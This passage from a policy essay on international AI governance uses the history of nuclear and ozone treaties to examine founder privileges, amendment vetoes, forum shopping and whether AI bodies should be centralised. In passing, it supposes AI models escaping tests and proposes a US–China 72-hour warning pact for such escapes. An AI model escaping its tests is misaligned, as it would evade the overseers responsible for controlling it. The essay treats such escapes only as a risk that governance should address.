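All three treaties spread to most of the world, but only the Montreal Protocol also required its founders to give up much more than they had at first. A small agreement that gains many members may still be weak. Pax Silica, for example, more than tripled its signatories in about eight months without adding any binding duties.

The founders can also write terms that favour themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member keep nuclear weapons only if it had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, a condition five countries met. India has objected to this distinction ever since. An AI treaty that let a country train frontier models only if it had done so before 2027 would divide the world similarly, probably with the United States and China on one side and nearly everyone else on the other. Hatz notes that proposals for a club of technologically advanced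 states attract the same criticism.

Such terms are hard to change. Any amendment to the Partial Test Ban Treaty needs a majority that includes all three original parties. Other members called a conference in 1991 to turn the treaty into a complete test ban, but the proposal could not succeed because the United States and Britain opposed it.

Critics also say the partial test ban reduced the pressure for a complete one. The public had worried mostly about fallout, and that worry faded once the tests moved underground. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A complete ban opened for signature only in 1996, 33 years after the partial one, and is still not in force. This history gives the critics some support, but talks on a complete ban had already stalled for years when the three governments settled for less. Without the partial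 ban, the world might have had no ban at all and much more fallout.

An AI deal could have a similar effect. If the United States and China ran a successful alert channel for escaped models, politicians might feel less need to prevent escapes. But a record of 50 alerts in a year would be a strong argument for stricter rules.

Governments may also choose whichever agreement suits them best. If one group requires inspections of data centres and another only asks its members to attend a yearly meeting, a government that dislikes inspections can join the second and still tell its voters that it takes part in international AI governance. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that this will be particularly common between rivals such as the United States and China.

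GCSP's article, an opinion piece that first appeared in Forbes, takes the more hopeful view that governments almost never begin with a comprehensive system. It cites civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance as fields that grew from narrow, practical steps. The history only partly supports this. Today's aviation system was broad from the start, as fifty-two states signed its founding convention in 1944. Disease control fits the pattern better but grew very slowly. Twelve states held the first international conference on quarantine in 1851, but no agreement took effect until after a conference in 1892, and that agreement covered only cholera.

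The article has better evidence that AI rules can spread without anyone joining an agreement. California, South Korea's law and a Chinese standards framework all use a reference point near 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's RAISE Act requires companies to report serious incidents within about 72 hours. If several governments adopted similar thresholds and deadlines for their own reasons, they could later turn them into a treaty that required few changes to their domestic laws. Governments would be able to agree on such a treaty quickly, but it would mainly cover duties they were willing to impose anyway, which do not yet include limits on training.

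Drafters can reduce some of these risks at the start. The United States and China could, for example, sign a pact requiring each to warn the other within 72 hours when a model escapes a test. They could let any country with a frontier developer join at any time on the same terms, and allow a large majority to amend the pact without giving the founders a veto. If the pact expired after three years, they would have to reconsider whether warnings were enough, though a less interested government would also have an easy way out. Both governments might give up a veto over something as modest as a warning requirement, though probably not over a limit on training.

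### One body or many

If small agreements multiply, somebody has to decide whether to merge them. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked at earlier international bodies in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* and found good arguments for and against merging. A central body has more political weight and saves governments the expense of following many separate negotiations. But it takes a long time to set up and may be slow to adapt. It also faces a choice between wide membership and demanding rules, because reluctant states tend to join only if the rules are weak. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be an improvement, but that being stuck with a bad one might be worse than having many separate bodies.

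The Carnegie Endowment thinks a single body is unlikely and expects a *regime complex*, a set of overlapping institutions in which none has authority over the others. Climate policy already works like this, with separate treaties, scientific panels, funds and smaller groups of countries. Carnegie thinks this arrangement would let governments work on several AI problems at once, choose different members for each, and make progress before anyone has ratified a treaty. The disadvantages are duplicated work, gaps and more opportunities to pick whichever institution has the most favorable rules. Carnegie treats cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers has left its governance badly fragmented.

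By the end of 2026, AI governance looked much as Carnegie had predicted. That summer's meetings also supported Cihon, Maas and Kemp's point about expense. Tanner and colleagues describe a G7 summit, the UN's Global Dialogue and another UN summit on AI within about six weeks, and China's Shanghai conference followed soon after. A large foreign ministry can send different people to each, but a small one may have only one official who understands AI.

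Some international efforts overlap. The UN and WAICO both aim to build capacity in developing countries, and two international expert reports, both led by Bengio, assess the risks. But no international body inspects data centres or checks what developers are training. More forums are unlikely to change that, because the two countries with the most frontier developers would have to accept the inspections.

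The best structure probably differs by task. Countries can compare testing methods in several groups at once, and if one group collapses the others can continue. A limit on AI training needs a single set of rules that binds both the United States and China, since a developer could exploit any difference between two sets. The body that sets those rules does not also have to train engineers in countries such as Laos.

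Hatz's review of nuclear comparisons also offers little support for copying any one institution. Most of the studies of an "IAEA for AI" that she discusses stress that the model fits poorly, partly because AI changes faster than such agencies do. Many favour combining features from several bodies. She finds the comparison useful for more than its warnings, even where the two technologies differ, because it gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence and shows that governments have considered far more radical ideas than they do now.

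Timing also mattered in that history. According to one of the studies Hatz reviews, the shock of the atomic bomb led officials between 1944 and 1951 to seriously consider an international body that would control all dangerous nuclear work. Support faded as the Cold War began and governments worried about sovereignty and secrecy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968, and it let five countries keep their bombs.
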